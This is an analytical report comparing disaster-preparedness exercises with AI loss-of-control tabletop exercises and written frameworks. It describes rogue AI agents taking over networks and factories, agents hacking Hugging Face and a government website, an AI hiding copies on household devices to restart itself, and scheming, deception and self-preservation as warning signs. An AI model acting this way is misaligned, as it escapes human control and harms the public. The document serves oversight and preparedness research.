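More than 300 people from 15 federal agencies, 20 state agencies, 13 parishes (Louisiana's counties) and five volunteer organisations attended the main sessions on 16–23 July 2004. Madhu Beriwal, who headed the contractor that ran the project, called the sessions "planning workshops" in Senate testimony, *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006). They were also workshops in HSEEP terms, although the participants worked from a detailed scenario.

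FEMA's *Hurricane Pam Exercise Concludes* (2004) describes a simulated hurricane with winds of 120 miles an hour, up to 20 inches of rain and a storm surge that topped the levees around New Orleans. In the scenario, more than a million people left and the storm destroyed at least 500,000 buildings. The planners expected 67,000 deaths and assumed that another 200,000 to 300,000 people would need evacuating after the storm.

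By 6 August, the contractor had turned the notes into a 120-page draft plan covering search and rescue, shelter, temporary housing, medical care, schools and debris. Under the plan, rescue teams would take people to the nearest dry ground, where paramedics would decide who needed care most urgently. Others would then move the patients to larger staging areas with temporary medical facilities, so rescuers would have somewhere to send them once the hospitals were full or flooded.

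#### What the planners left unfinished

The planners had proposed 14 topics. FEMA considered this too expensive, so the state cut six, including evacuation before landfall. Witnesses told the Senate that other plans and studies already covered evacuation, and that the limited money would do more good if spent on the aftermath. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired the committee, complained that the cuts had removed an evacuation exercise and led planners to simulate a less severe storm, according to Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006).

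Progress then stopped when FEMA postponed a follow-up workshop in September 2004 because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel. That was about 1% of what FEMA eventually committed to the project. The Senate report also blames Louisiana for not paying for the travel itself.

The transport workshop finally took place in late July 2005. It was meant to cover the delivery of supplies, but participants concentrated on the buses needed to move rescued people to shelters. They judged transport planning for buses and people "less than 10% done". The head of emergency preparedness in New Orleans told them the city had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers.

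Participants agreed that agencies should have 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall. A FEMA official had estimated that moving 75,000 people a day would take 5,000 buses a day. If the official meant separate vehicles, the agreed fleet was 12% of what was needed. If the official meant bus journeys, each vehicle would have had to make more than eight a day through a flooded region.

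A workshop on temporary medical care ended on 24 August. The contractor rushed a draft transport plan to FEMA on 27 August, and Katrina struck two days later.

#### What Katrina showed

Nobody had trained with the plan or tested it before Katrina, but officials used the draft they had. FEMA made copies for its staff, and its coordinator in Louisiana brought in the contractor's employees to remind people what they had agreed. In the early hours of 28 August, the day before landfall, staff in the national coordination centre searched the draft and found federal tasks that nobody had begun.

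The rescue plan worked as far as its second step. Crews saved thousands of people and took some of them to two of the three planned staging areas, where the medical arrangements proved crucial. But they left many others on dry ground for days without food, water or onward transport. Federal, state and local officials had all known they needed buses, but none had arranged enough. Planners had also never worked out how to evacuate patients from flooded hospitals.

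Over the weekend before landfall, Louisiana's Colonel Smith spoke of things that the state's "best planners hadn't even thought about". *The New Orleans Scenario*, another chapter of the Senate report, says it would not have taken the best planners to spot the problems. Officials were searching for copies of the unfinished Pam drafts that weekend.

The need for transport had been known even longer. A 2001 work plan for the project called for finding extra vehicles, and a 2002 study estimated that about 100,000 people in the New Orleans area had no transport. Pam did show the agencies that would depend on the drivers that there were too few of them, much as the chlorine town's players learned that nobody could test the houses. But New Orleans officials already knew about the shortage, so it was new mainly to the people who had been counting on the buses.

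The strongest candidate for a new capability from Pam is the medical staging areas, which its participants designed. They gave responders in Louisiana a way to treat people that was usable even while the plan was a draft. The Senate report does not compare them with plans elsewhere, so it does not show whether the idea was new to emergency medicine. The report concludes that Pam improved the response to Katrina and that finishing it earlier would have helped far more. The evidence supports this, although much of the praise for the plan came from people who had commissioned or written it.

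### Crimson Contagion: from discussion to a functional exercise

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion in 2019 to prepare for an emergency in which FEMA would not lead the response. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes four events. HHS staff held an internal tabletop in January, and officials from Chicago and Illinois joined a second one in April. A federal seminar followed in May, and then a functional exercise from 13 to 16 August. Older HSEEP guidance places seminars before tabletops, but the series still moved from discussion to operations.

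The functional exercise involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private health organisations. In the scenario, a new strain of influenza had spread from China, and play began 47 days after the first American case. Forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. The stockpiled vaccine did not match the virus, so at best it could serve as a first dose.

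HHS concluded that the exercise had "confirmed" serious gaps in authority, funding and supplies. That word suggests HHS had expected the gaps, and the details largely support this.

| Gap | Where it came up in the series | Earlier signs |
|---|---|---|
| Use of the Stafford Act in a pandemic | Earlier events, then a policy meeting during the functional exercise | Officials had similar doubts at TOPOFF 2 in 2003 |
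| Money for vaccine and supplies | The same policy meeting | HHS had needed extra money from Congress in past outbreaks |
| Power to make companies produce supplies | The same policy meeting | None given by HHS |
| Capacity to manufacture supplies | HHS does not say | Reviews after the 2009 influenza pandemic had raised supply chains |
| Two agencies sending rival briefings | Live play in the functional exercise | Officials had agreed in discussion that HHS would produce a single one |

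#### Authority and the limits of agreement

Under federal plans, HHS would lead the response to a pandemic, but it had no mechanism for giving tasks to other departments and little money to pay them. In a hurricane, FEMA can assign tasks to other departments and pay them from a disaster fund governed by the Stafford Act. Participants didn't know whether a pandemic would qualify for that fund.

Discussion had made leadership look more settled than it was. In a 90-minute tabletop before the main series, senior officials agreed that HHS would be in charge, and officials at the May seminar confirmed this. As the functional exercise approached, their representatives turned out to disagree about what being in charge meant. Some thought HHS would lead the entire response, while others expected it to handle health and leave the wider consequences to FEMA.

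Participants used the second interpretation in August. On the first day, HHS sent the White House a briefing for senior leaders. On the second, FEMA sent one too, using its normal template and distribution list, and some of its information differed from HHS's. Senior officials didn't know which to rely on. Everyone had agreed in principle that HHS would write one briefing for the whole government, but FEMA's staff evidently carried on with their usual routine. A facilitator might have caught this at the seminar by asking FEMA what would happen to its own briefing.

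The functional exercise was well suited to finding shortfalls in existing arrangements, and it exposed other practical ones. HHS and FEMA used different information systems, so staff had to copy requests by hand from one to the other. Without a standard form, states sent equipment requests as essays. Some employees who were told to work from home had no laptop, or couldn't connect because too many colleagues were already online.

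#### Funding and manufacturing

The doubts about funding arose on the third day, when the National Security Council called a "snap" meeting by video, which 24 of the 29 invited departments and agencies joined. Participants said that manufacturing vaccines alone would cost $6.2 billion, and that HHS would have to ask Congress for money, which could take two months or more while other countries bought up the available supplies. They were also unsure whether the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other customers, would help in a pandemic.

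Although the meeting was part of a functional exercise, the officials in it only talked, so the same questions could have come up in a tabletop. The simulated pandemic may have added urgency and ensured that the right people attended, but finance was the scheduled theme for that day, so the planners had clearly expected it to be a problem.

The manufacturing gap is the hardest to trace. HHS found that the United States could not make enough vaccine, protective equipment, needles or syringes for a severe pandemic, and that foreign factories would not make up the difference. HHS does not explain who raised the problem or when. A functional exercise could not have measured factory output, so the evidence must have come from industry data or people who already knew. Reports after the 2009 influenza pandemic had covered supply chains for protective equipment, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance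 and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*.

Discussion alone was therefore enough to reveal the doubts about the Stafford Act, and probably those about funding. It did not reveal the rival briefings, and the evidence does not show whether it revealed the lack of manufacturing capacity or only repeated what was already known.

#### What followed

HHS recommended a $10 billion emergency fund for vaccines and supplies, clearer legal powers and more domestic manufacturing. Its report is dated January 2020, when COVID-19 was already spreading in China. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, says the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. That criticism is fair for the easier ones, such as deciding who briefs the White House, but nobody could have built a vaccine industry in the five months after August 2019. In September 2019, the president ordered HHS to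 estimate the cost of expanding vaccine production, but HHS does not credit the exercise with prompting the order.

HHS had thought a nationwide emergency declaration under the Stafford Act unlikely, but the president issued one for COVID-19 in March 2020. The legal power already existed, and officials had lacked only a precedent for using it on that scale.

The manufacturing capacity came later, because of the pandemic itself. *Advancing development of medical countermeasures* reports that large investments during COVID-19 expanded production, but manufacturers are struggling to maintain it now that demand has fallen and federal money is short. It also warns that buildings and equipment are not enough without trained staff and factories that keep producing between emergencies. The smallpox programme had much the same problem with its vaccinators.

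### Discovery, novelty and follow-through

In the three exercises, politicians learned how quickly smallpox vaccine would run out, federal planners learned that New Orleans lacked bus drivers, and HHS learned that FEMA would send its own briefing.

Before each of the three exercises, specialists had identified the main needs it would reveal, and some had asked for money to meet them. Most of these needs were shortages rather than missing capabilities, since the country had some vaccine, buses and factories. If the criteria for a discovery are applied strictly, almost nothing qualifies except perhaps Pam's medical staging areas, and nobody seems to have checked whether another state already had those.

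Whether officials acted on a finding had little to do with whether it was new. The smallpox shortage was the least original finding of the three exercises, because the organisers put it on a slide, yet the government went furthest in fixing it. One buyer could order the product needed from a company already under contract, and two attacks had just made the danger hard to ignore. Providing buses for New Orleans required the city, the state and FEMA to act together, and each could assume that another would do it. HHS needed Congress to provide money and legal powers for a disease that did not yet exist. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that officials are more likely to act on a finding when one organisation can meet the need by itself.

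Europe has had similar trouble acting on recommendations. *Assessing public health preparedness and response in the European Union* compared ten official lessons from COVID-19 with recommendations from earlier exercises and reviews, and found similar recommendations for eight of them, some dating from 2005. The overlap is less damning because some of the lessons are very general. One is that preparedness needs constant investment, which almost any exercise could have recommended.

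The three American exercises also look better in hindsight than they should. People remember them because something similar happened soon afterwards, and are much less likely to remember an exercise about a disaster that never came. All three dealt with hazards that specialists had studied for decades, so players had little left to discover. An emergency with no precedent and few experts would be a better test of whether discussion can find a capability nobody has thought of.

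## What have AI loss-of-control exercises found missing?

An AI system outside anyone's control would come close to being such an emergency, and researchers and officials have rehearsed one several times since early 2025. RAND, an American research organisation, has published the most detailed results. Its players wanted ways to shut down infected machines, trace the AI system responsible and fight back against it. Most of these needs followed closely from the scenario RAND had written, and there is no sign that anyone checked whether an agency or company could already meet them. The findings look stronger where other groups found the same gaps using different scenarios.

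### How a "Day After" exercise works

RAND's Infinite Potential series simulates crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition that usually means AI able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Rich Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. At two hours a session, that is roughly 13 players per run. A later RAND web page, *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, gives the number of simulations as "hundreds".

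Smith and colleagues describe the format in their report on one scenario, Robot Insurgency. Ten to 16 people take part without any preparation. In this scenario, they played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a security crisis, and the facilitator played the national security advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

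In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news, and answers their questions. The facilitator then takes them through their objectives, the options their fictional staff have drawn up, and the likely consequences. In the second turn, the story moves forward, the situation usually gets worse, and the group repeats the same steps. At the end, the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some sessions add the look back described earlier, which RAND calls backcasting.

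During each run, notetakers record the questions the players struggle with, the capabilities they want and the playbooks they need. After several runs, analysts compare the notes and write an after-action report. RAND's players had no plan for responding to a rogue AI system, so analysts could not judge their performance against one. The report is therefore mostly a list of things that somebody would have to work out.

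RAND calls these events both games and exercises. In HSEEP terms they are tabletop exercises, because RAND writes the second turn in advance and the players' decisions in the first turn do not seem to change it.

Smith and colleagues expect the US government to make much of its AGI policy in response to particular crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain to deal with in advance. The sessions last only two hours so that they can reach many kinds of people, since a diplomat may think of something that a computer scientist would not.

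### The Robot Insurgency scenario

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published its report that October. The scenario opens in late 2025 or early 2026 with a huge cyberattack on the United States. Driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies have malfunctioned, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible, and the players have to advise the president on how to respond and how to prevent another attack.

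A week later in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents (AI systems that can act on their own) carried out the attack. No person or government controls them. They have spread through computer networks around the world and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows what their goals are.

In every run, players argued about who was behind the first attack. If it was China, they considered it an act of war and wanted an assertive response to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI system, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess could be disastrous.

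Players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

Smith and colleagues list six other issues that decisions depended on. Players in all four runs wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and not knowing pushed them towards more aggressive action. All four groups also asked whether the government could shut down selected machines instead of all of them. Players didn't know which infrastructure to unplug first, and fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was less specific than they wanted. They were unsure how much economic and social harm their own emergency measures would cause. Two groups discussed how the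 public would react, including whether people might themselves start fighting the machines. In the second turn, players wanted to understand the agents' motives and find a way to communicate with them.

### Seven capabilities and five playbooks

RAND's analysts drew up a list of seven capabilities from these discussions. The last column shows how many runs each one came up in, where Smith and colleagues report the number.

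| Capability | What players wanted to be able to do | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted shutdown | Switch off infected or vulnerable machines, working with the companies that make and operate them | All four |
| Rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks | Capture and study the AI model, trace its origin or owner, and tell an accident from an attack | All four for tracing the attack; otherwise not given |
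| Flexible deterrence | Discourage China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis | Not given |
| Counterattack | Attack the rogue AI agents | All four |
| Secure communications | Reach companies, allies and the public when the agents may have compromised ordinary networks | One |
| Backup systems | Restore finance, food supply, health care and other essential services | All four |
| Back channel to China | Coordinate a response through contacts made before the crisis | All four |

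Players had doubts about the first item because they thought the government had little ability to shut down such machines and would need help from many companies, some of them foreign. Two groups that did the backcasting step also discussed whether shutdown switches in so many products would threaten security and civil rights. Some players suggested building the switch physically into each machine, in case attackers had already taken over its software.

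The five playbooks overlap with the capabilities. All four groups wanted a plan for arranging international cooperation quickly. At least some players in every run also wanted a plan for continuing to develop AI during a cyberattack, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI. The other three playbooks cover shutting down vulnerable infrastructure, setting rules of engagement for a threat that exists mainly in computer networks, and communicating with the public.

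Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree. Some players thought civilians should help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

Many players believed that an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they do in the second turn, so they focused mainly on preparation. Smith and colleagues list rapid analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan as the priorities. Players said the United States had not yet done the thinking needed to write such a plan.

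### Who the players were

This last judgement would carry more weight if most of the players had worked in government. RAND's participant table gives these numbers:

| Run | Current or former government officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 33 |

Analysts outnumbered officials by almost two to one, and 11 of the 17 officials played in the fourth exercise. In the third, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Most of them presumably knew more about AI than the average official but less about what federal agencies can do in an emergency. When the report says that players in all exercises wanted something, those players were one group of officials and three groups made up largely of researchers.

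Officials in the fourth run made many of the same requests as the analysts, so those requests did not come only from professional AI risk researchers.

Other useful people seem to have been absent. The current officials came from the Departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and from the intelligence agencies. Smith and colleagues do not mention the Department of Energy or the Department of Homeland Security, whose list of critical sectors the players had to fall back on. They recruited outside analysts from universities and think tanks, but mention nobody from an AI developer, a robot manufacturer or a power company. Apparently no operator was there who could have told players whether a fleet of driverless cars can be stopped remotely.

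This matters because the players said that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies and that a shutdown would depend on those companies. Someone would have to ask the companies whether such a capability exists.

### What the scenario had already supplied

The scenario partly determined several of the findings. In it, the government was already considering shutting down digital systems, though players doubted that a general shutdown was feasible and asked for a more selective one.

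Attribution is similar. The designers hid the attacker's identity and asked players how to deal with the uncertainty, and the players then asked for better ways to identify attackers. More interestingly, the players showed how badly the possible responses conflicted. An official who expected to start with general defensive measures and identify the attacker later would learn that some of the biggest decisions have to be made before then.

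Players also received ready-made options from their fictional staff. Smith and colleagues do not reproduce these options, so readers can't tell which of the players' requests repeated one of them. The designers also made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs, to sharpen the discussion. If an early group had asked for a back channel to China and the designers had then added one to the options, later groups would have been more likely to ask for it too. Nothing suggests that this happened, but four slightly different runs are weaker evidence of agreement than four identical ones.

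The analysts inferred some needs that players didn't state. Notetakers recorded capabilities "implied to be useful" by the discussion as well as those that players named. Rapid analysis of AI models, one of the report's three priorities, was partly inferred in this way. Players said it would be important to understand the rogue system and valuable to capture a copy, and the analysts concluded that the government needed a standing ability to do so. The conclusion is reasonable, but another analyst might have concluded that the government needed a contract with an AI company.

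The designers had less influence on the request for secure communications. Players in one run reasoned that agents spread across the world's networks would probably have compromised telephones and email too, which would undermine every plan that depended on calling companies and allies. Discussion exercises are meant to produce this kind of reasoning. The need is already familiar from ordinary hacking, though, where intruders may be reading the defenders' messages.

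Most of the seven capabilities already exist to some extent. The United States traces cyberattacks, deters other states and keeps backups of important systems, and the players mainly wanted it to do these things faster or on a larger scale.

The counterattack is different, because players could describe what they wanted but not how to do it. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Nobody in the exercise could show that either would work against agents with copies in many countries. Even so, this gap would not meet the earlier criteria for a discovery, because specialists had been discussing loss of control for years and RAND chose the subject for that reason.

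Nobody played the agents, so players also couldn't try out a counterattack. In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, a participant describes a different kind of simulation, in which they played a rogue AI across the table from the US president and his chief of staff. That exercise followed AI 2027, a forecast in which AI helps to build better AI and surpasses humans by the end of 2027. Weak plans would be easier to spot if an opponent could move to another data centre when players isolated the first, though the opponent would still be a person guessing what an AI system might do.

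### Three exercises in Europe

In 2026 RAND's European branch ran the format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports one session per country, each with 15 to 20 officials playing members of a cabinet. The three sessions had 45 to 60 officials in total, about three times as many as the four American runs.

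In the scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer has government backing, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety restrictions. This model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but it has no similar way to pressure people running the new model.

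The officials spent much of their time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or a routine problem. They found it hard to act against a company the state had funded, because doing so meant admitting a mistake and damaging a strategic asset. They also had no independent way to judge how dangerous the model was, so they had to rely on the developer's assessment.

The discussions produced six priorities, most of which would also matter if an AI system were acting without human control. The second column is an inference from comparing the two scenarios.

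| Priority in the European exercises | Would it carry over to loss of control? |
|---|---|
| Agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis | Yes. The early activity of a rogue agent could look like ordinary hacking |
| Regular reviews of cyberdefences | Yes. The same power, water and government systems would be at risk |
| Independent ability to evaluate AI risks | Yes. A developer that has lost control of a model may not understand what it is doing |
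| Specific advice for the people and organisations most exposed | Yes, though officials would know less about what to advise |
| International arrangements that can start quickly | Yes, but they would have to include rivals as well as allies |
| Information from developers | Partly. A developer can explain how its model works but may not know where the copies are |

The second turn is the closest to loss of control, because no single company can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. But people are still behind the attacks. The police can look for them, and they want something recognisable, usually money, so the officials had no reason to ask how to fight an AI system or work out its motives. The three sessions therefore neither support nor weaken the American findings on those questions.

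The thresholds are the most useful addition. They are missing from the Robot Insurgency lists, probably because that scenario starts with 26 deaths and attacks across the country, so the crisis is already obvious. In an emergency that built up slowly, officials would have to decide when to act, and they might spend days deciding. Planners who relied on Robot Insurgency alone could easily overlook this delay.

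### Other published exercises

In April 2026, RAND published another report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Health agencies already do both, so this is another shortfall in existing capabilities, and it relates more to the virus than to AI. The scenario involves misuse and an accident, so it provides little evidence about an AI system that nobody controls.

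*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an earlier scenario that has more in common with Robot Insurgency. China begins a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI. Over six runs, players repeatedly needed to know whether claims like the company's were true, and wanted the government to be able to find out.

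The need to understand an AI system, preferably without depending on its developer, came up in three quite different scenarios and in four countries. It has broader support than any other gap these exercises found. However, the results are not fully independent, because RAND was involved every time and used much the same format. Most people who follow AI policy could also have named this need beforehand.

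In a real incident in July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agent's hacking only after someone had notified the FBI. A government that relied on OpenAI for warning would have had no warning before the FBI was notified.

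Organisations outside RAND have published less detail. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held a simulation in Washington on 8 April 2025. According to its paper *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), players received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. They then learned of signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI. Some players represented American agencies and others China, so the American side had to deal with a real person when it wanted cooperation.

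One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. He also doubted that anyone could write a plan covering all of them. This agrees with what RAND's players said about a response plan, but the institute's account has no list of capabilities to compare with RAND's.

In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*, urges governments to start assessing and addressing the most difficult scenarios immediately. It presents its findings as preliminary and as a basis for more detailed planning.

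### Companies rehearse the aftermath

AI companies are holding exercises of their own. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, 9 October), Curi (2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, which might be carried out by a group of rogue agents or by a person misusing an available model. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

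The planning seems largely political. Curi describes executives preparing for a public revolt against AI, and for Democrats in Congress moving quickly to shut the technology down. They are mainly educating members of Congress, because they want to influence the laws that politicians will turn to after a disaster. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's teams work through a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

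These rehearsals might still have uncovered practical gaps, such as being unable to find every running copy of a model. But the companies hold them in private, so governments planning a response can't learn from the results. Curi mentions a proposal for a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI, which resembles the shutdown that RAND's players wanted. The proposal has support from both parties and some of the industry. Experts have questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems, and RAND's players had the same doubt about connected machines.

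Five days after Curi's report, Lawson (2026) objected to the whole approach in *The Day After 2*, an essay on AI and cybersecurity policy. Lawson thinks AI companies are repeating a story that cybersecurity policymakers have heard for 30 years, in which disaster is inevitable, the public will panic and only the aftermath will make Washington act. Journalists then treat the scenario as evidence of the threat, and readers assume that if serious people are worried enough to rehearse, there must be something to worry about.

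Press coverage gives some support to this. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* retold Curi's story under a headline about "a runaway AI wreaking havoc". Curi's story was mainly about the political reaction and included human attackers among the possible causes.

Lawson traces the phrase "the day after" to a 1983 television film about nuclear war, which 100 million Americans watched. RAND adopted the phrase for its exercises in the early 1990s. In the scenario of a 1996 RAND study, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and on its own neighbours during a Middle East crisis. Lawson points out that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective Iranian response.

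This example shows that a vivid scenario can be a poor forecast. The study may still have been useful, because planners may need a defence against an attack that never comes. Lawson accepts that contingency planning is important and that some researchers are making wargames more systematic. Lawson objects mainly to organisations that use a frightening story to sell something, and compares corporate exercises of this kind to marketing.

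RAND, however, describes its exercises as being about "not prediction but preparedness", in Girven's words, and Smith and colleagues call AGI hypothetical and say it is unclear how a loss of control might occur. The period in which Robot Insurgency is set has passed without an attack like the one in the scenario, which would count against a forecast but matters little for an exercise. RAND also doesn't sell AI models, though its funding for this work includes gifts from donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who have long supported research on AI risk. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

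Lawson's warning still applies to how people read RAND's results. Players told RAND what they would lack if AI agents took over the world's networks, a premise they had to accept to play. Their answers would be the same whether the chance of such a crisis was one in ten or one in a million. A government deciding how much to spend on a shutdown capability would have to estimate that chance from other sources, such as tests of AI models or records of real incidents.

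## Could written analysis or real incidents find the same gaps?

Written analysis and real incidents could find most of the same gaps. Analysts have named nearly all the needs that RAND's players named. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website and exposed some of the same weaknesses. Players seem better at noticing how one need interferes with another, while analysts have thought further ahead, to what happens after officials shut down an AI system.

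### Three written analyses

RAND published its own analysis on 30 July 2025, two to three months before its report on the Robot Insurgency exercise. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no agreement on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection depends mostly on AI developers, who test models before release and monitor them afterwards, with little outside checking. A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use, and people can modify an open-source model without anyone else seeing.

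Somani and colleagues also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain an AI system, and containment may fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. They recommend that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents, and that developers write escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. These rehearsals would practise an existing protocol, whereas Smith and colleagues used exercises to find out what a protocol would need.

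*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a framework from Wichita State University, begins later in the crisis, when an AI system is already out of control. It proposes that responders contain the system by targeting what it needs to operate: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. In the mildest cases (Class 0), a developer isolates the system without disrupting more than one data centre. In Class 1, governments shut down groups of data centres or cut networks. In Class 2, they shut down power and production, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people.

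Gruetzemacher suggests using a class of measures only when the incident is doing roughly as much damage as the measures would. The rule is sensible, but officials would have to estimate both amounts during a crisis. RAND's players were unsure how much harm their own emergency measures would cause.

The framework treats accidents differently from hostile systems. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast, for cases where AI systems might accidentally trigger one another, as trading programs do in a flash crash. If a system resists, officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. RAND's players faced agents that were attacking people, so they had little reason to ask for automatic breakers.

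Gruetzemacher also identifies the need to make sure no copy of the AI system survives before officials reconnect the networks, which RAND's players seem to have missed. If a copy survives, the crisis can start again. A system might hide parts of itself on household devices, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts it when governments relax. Some proposed remedies, such as an AI that hunts down other AI, are hypothetical. The surest remedy is to replace the equipment or leave it switched off.

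The invented chlorine town had a similar problem. The contractor had closed the valve, but nobody could say when a house was safe to enter. RAND's players asked for backup systems to restore essential services, but their list of seven capabilities includes no way to check that it is safe to reconnect those services. The scenario's last turn is set only a week after the first attack, which is probably too early for the question to come up.

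The framework has large gaps of its own. Gruetzemacher leaves out detection and verification, and acknowledges not having worked out international coordination, despite calling it essential.

The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the Washington simulation in April 2025, has since published a report on warning signs, *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026). The report adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats. It lists seven behaviours that could signal a loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing unintended goals, and gradually drifting from intended behaviour. It reports that all seven have already appeared, both in experiments and in deployed systems.

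Their warning levels run from 0, when there are no such signs anywhere, to 5, when controls have failed and harm is widespread. At level 1, the signs appear only in research. At level 3, several incidents in deployed systems follow a consistent pattern. Officials in RAND's European exercises wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, and a scale like this could help supply them. A government would still have to decide who acts at each level, because the institute has left concrete countermeasures to later publications.

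The institute's researchers relied mainly on four closed-door meetings with AI companies, academics and other experts, but also used interviews and two tabletop exercises. The exercises convinced them that policymakers and AI researchers have very different ideas of what a loss of control would involve. But the evidence they give for the seven behaviours comes from research and reported incidents, so the exercises probably contributed little to that list.

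### Finding hazards in a diagram

Analysts who write a list from their own judgement run into Schelling's problem that they can't include what would never occur to them. Engineers in aviation, rail and defence use a more systematic method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). They draw a diagram of who controls what, then ask the same questions about every command on it. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies the method to an AI company whose researchers use an agent that may not be trustworthy. It has four stages:

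1. Decide which losses to prevent and which conditions could lead to them. In one example, the company could lose its secret code if the agent sends it to outsiders.
2. Draw the people, teams and programs involved, with arrows for the commands they give and the feedback they receive. One arrow stands for the security team's command to shut the agent down.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. The team might fail to shut the agent down during a theft, shut it down when nothing is wrong, act too late, or keep it off for too long afterwards.
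4. Work out why this would happen, which produces a "loss scenario". The team might act too late because an urgent research project depends on the agent. Its members believe that closer monitoring will be enough, and they lack the authority to overrule the research managers. The agent keeps running and the code gets out.

No equipment fails in this scenario, so an engineer who looked only for faulty parts would miss it. Mylius also compared the results with an existing safety argument for the same company and found several causes that the argument had omitted. This is only modest evidence for STPA, because the argument was not meant to be complete.

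STPA can reveal a missing capability when a safety rule has nobody to enforce it. Suppose an analyst in the chlorine town wants to prevent people from being poisoned at home, and so sets a rule that nobody enters a house until its air is clean. The diagram shows no person or agency to enforce that rule, which is the same gap the school superintendent found at the tabletop. But the analyst would miss it if the diagram covered only the tank, the firefighters and the evacuation, and left out the journey home.

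Written analysis has found similar gaps in what AI developers publish. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used public safety frameworks and laws to describe how a typical developer governs its AI systems. They applied a method related to STPA and found four tasks with no named person or team in charge: setting access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a system, and reporting incidents. Somebody had the authority to expand a system's use, but the documents named nobody who could cut it back. The researchers acknowledge that companies may have assigned these jobs privately, but outsiders can't check.

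Carlucci and colleagues warn that different analysts would probably draw different diagrams and find different hazards. As with exercises, having several groups work independently would help.

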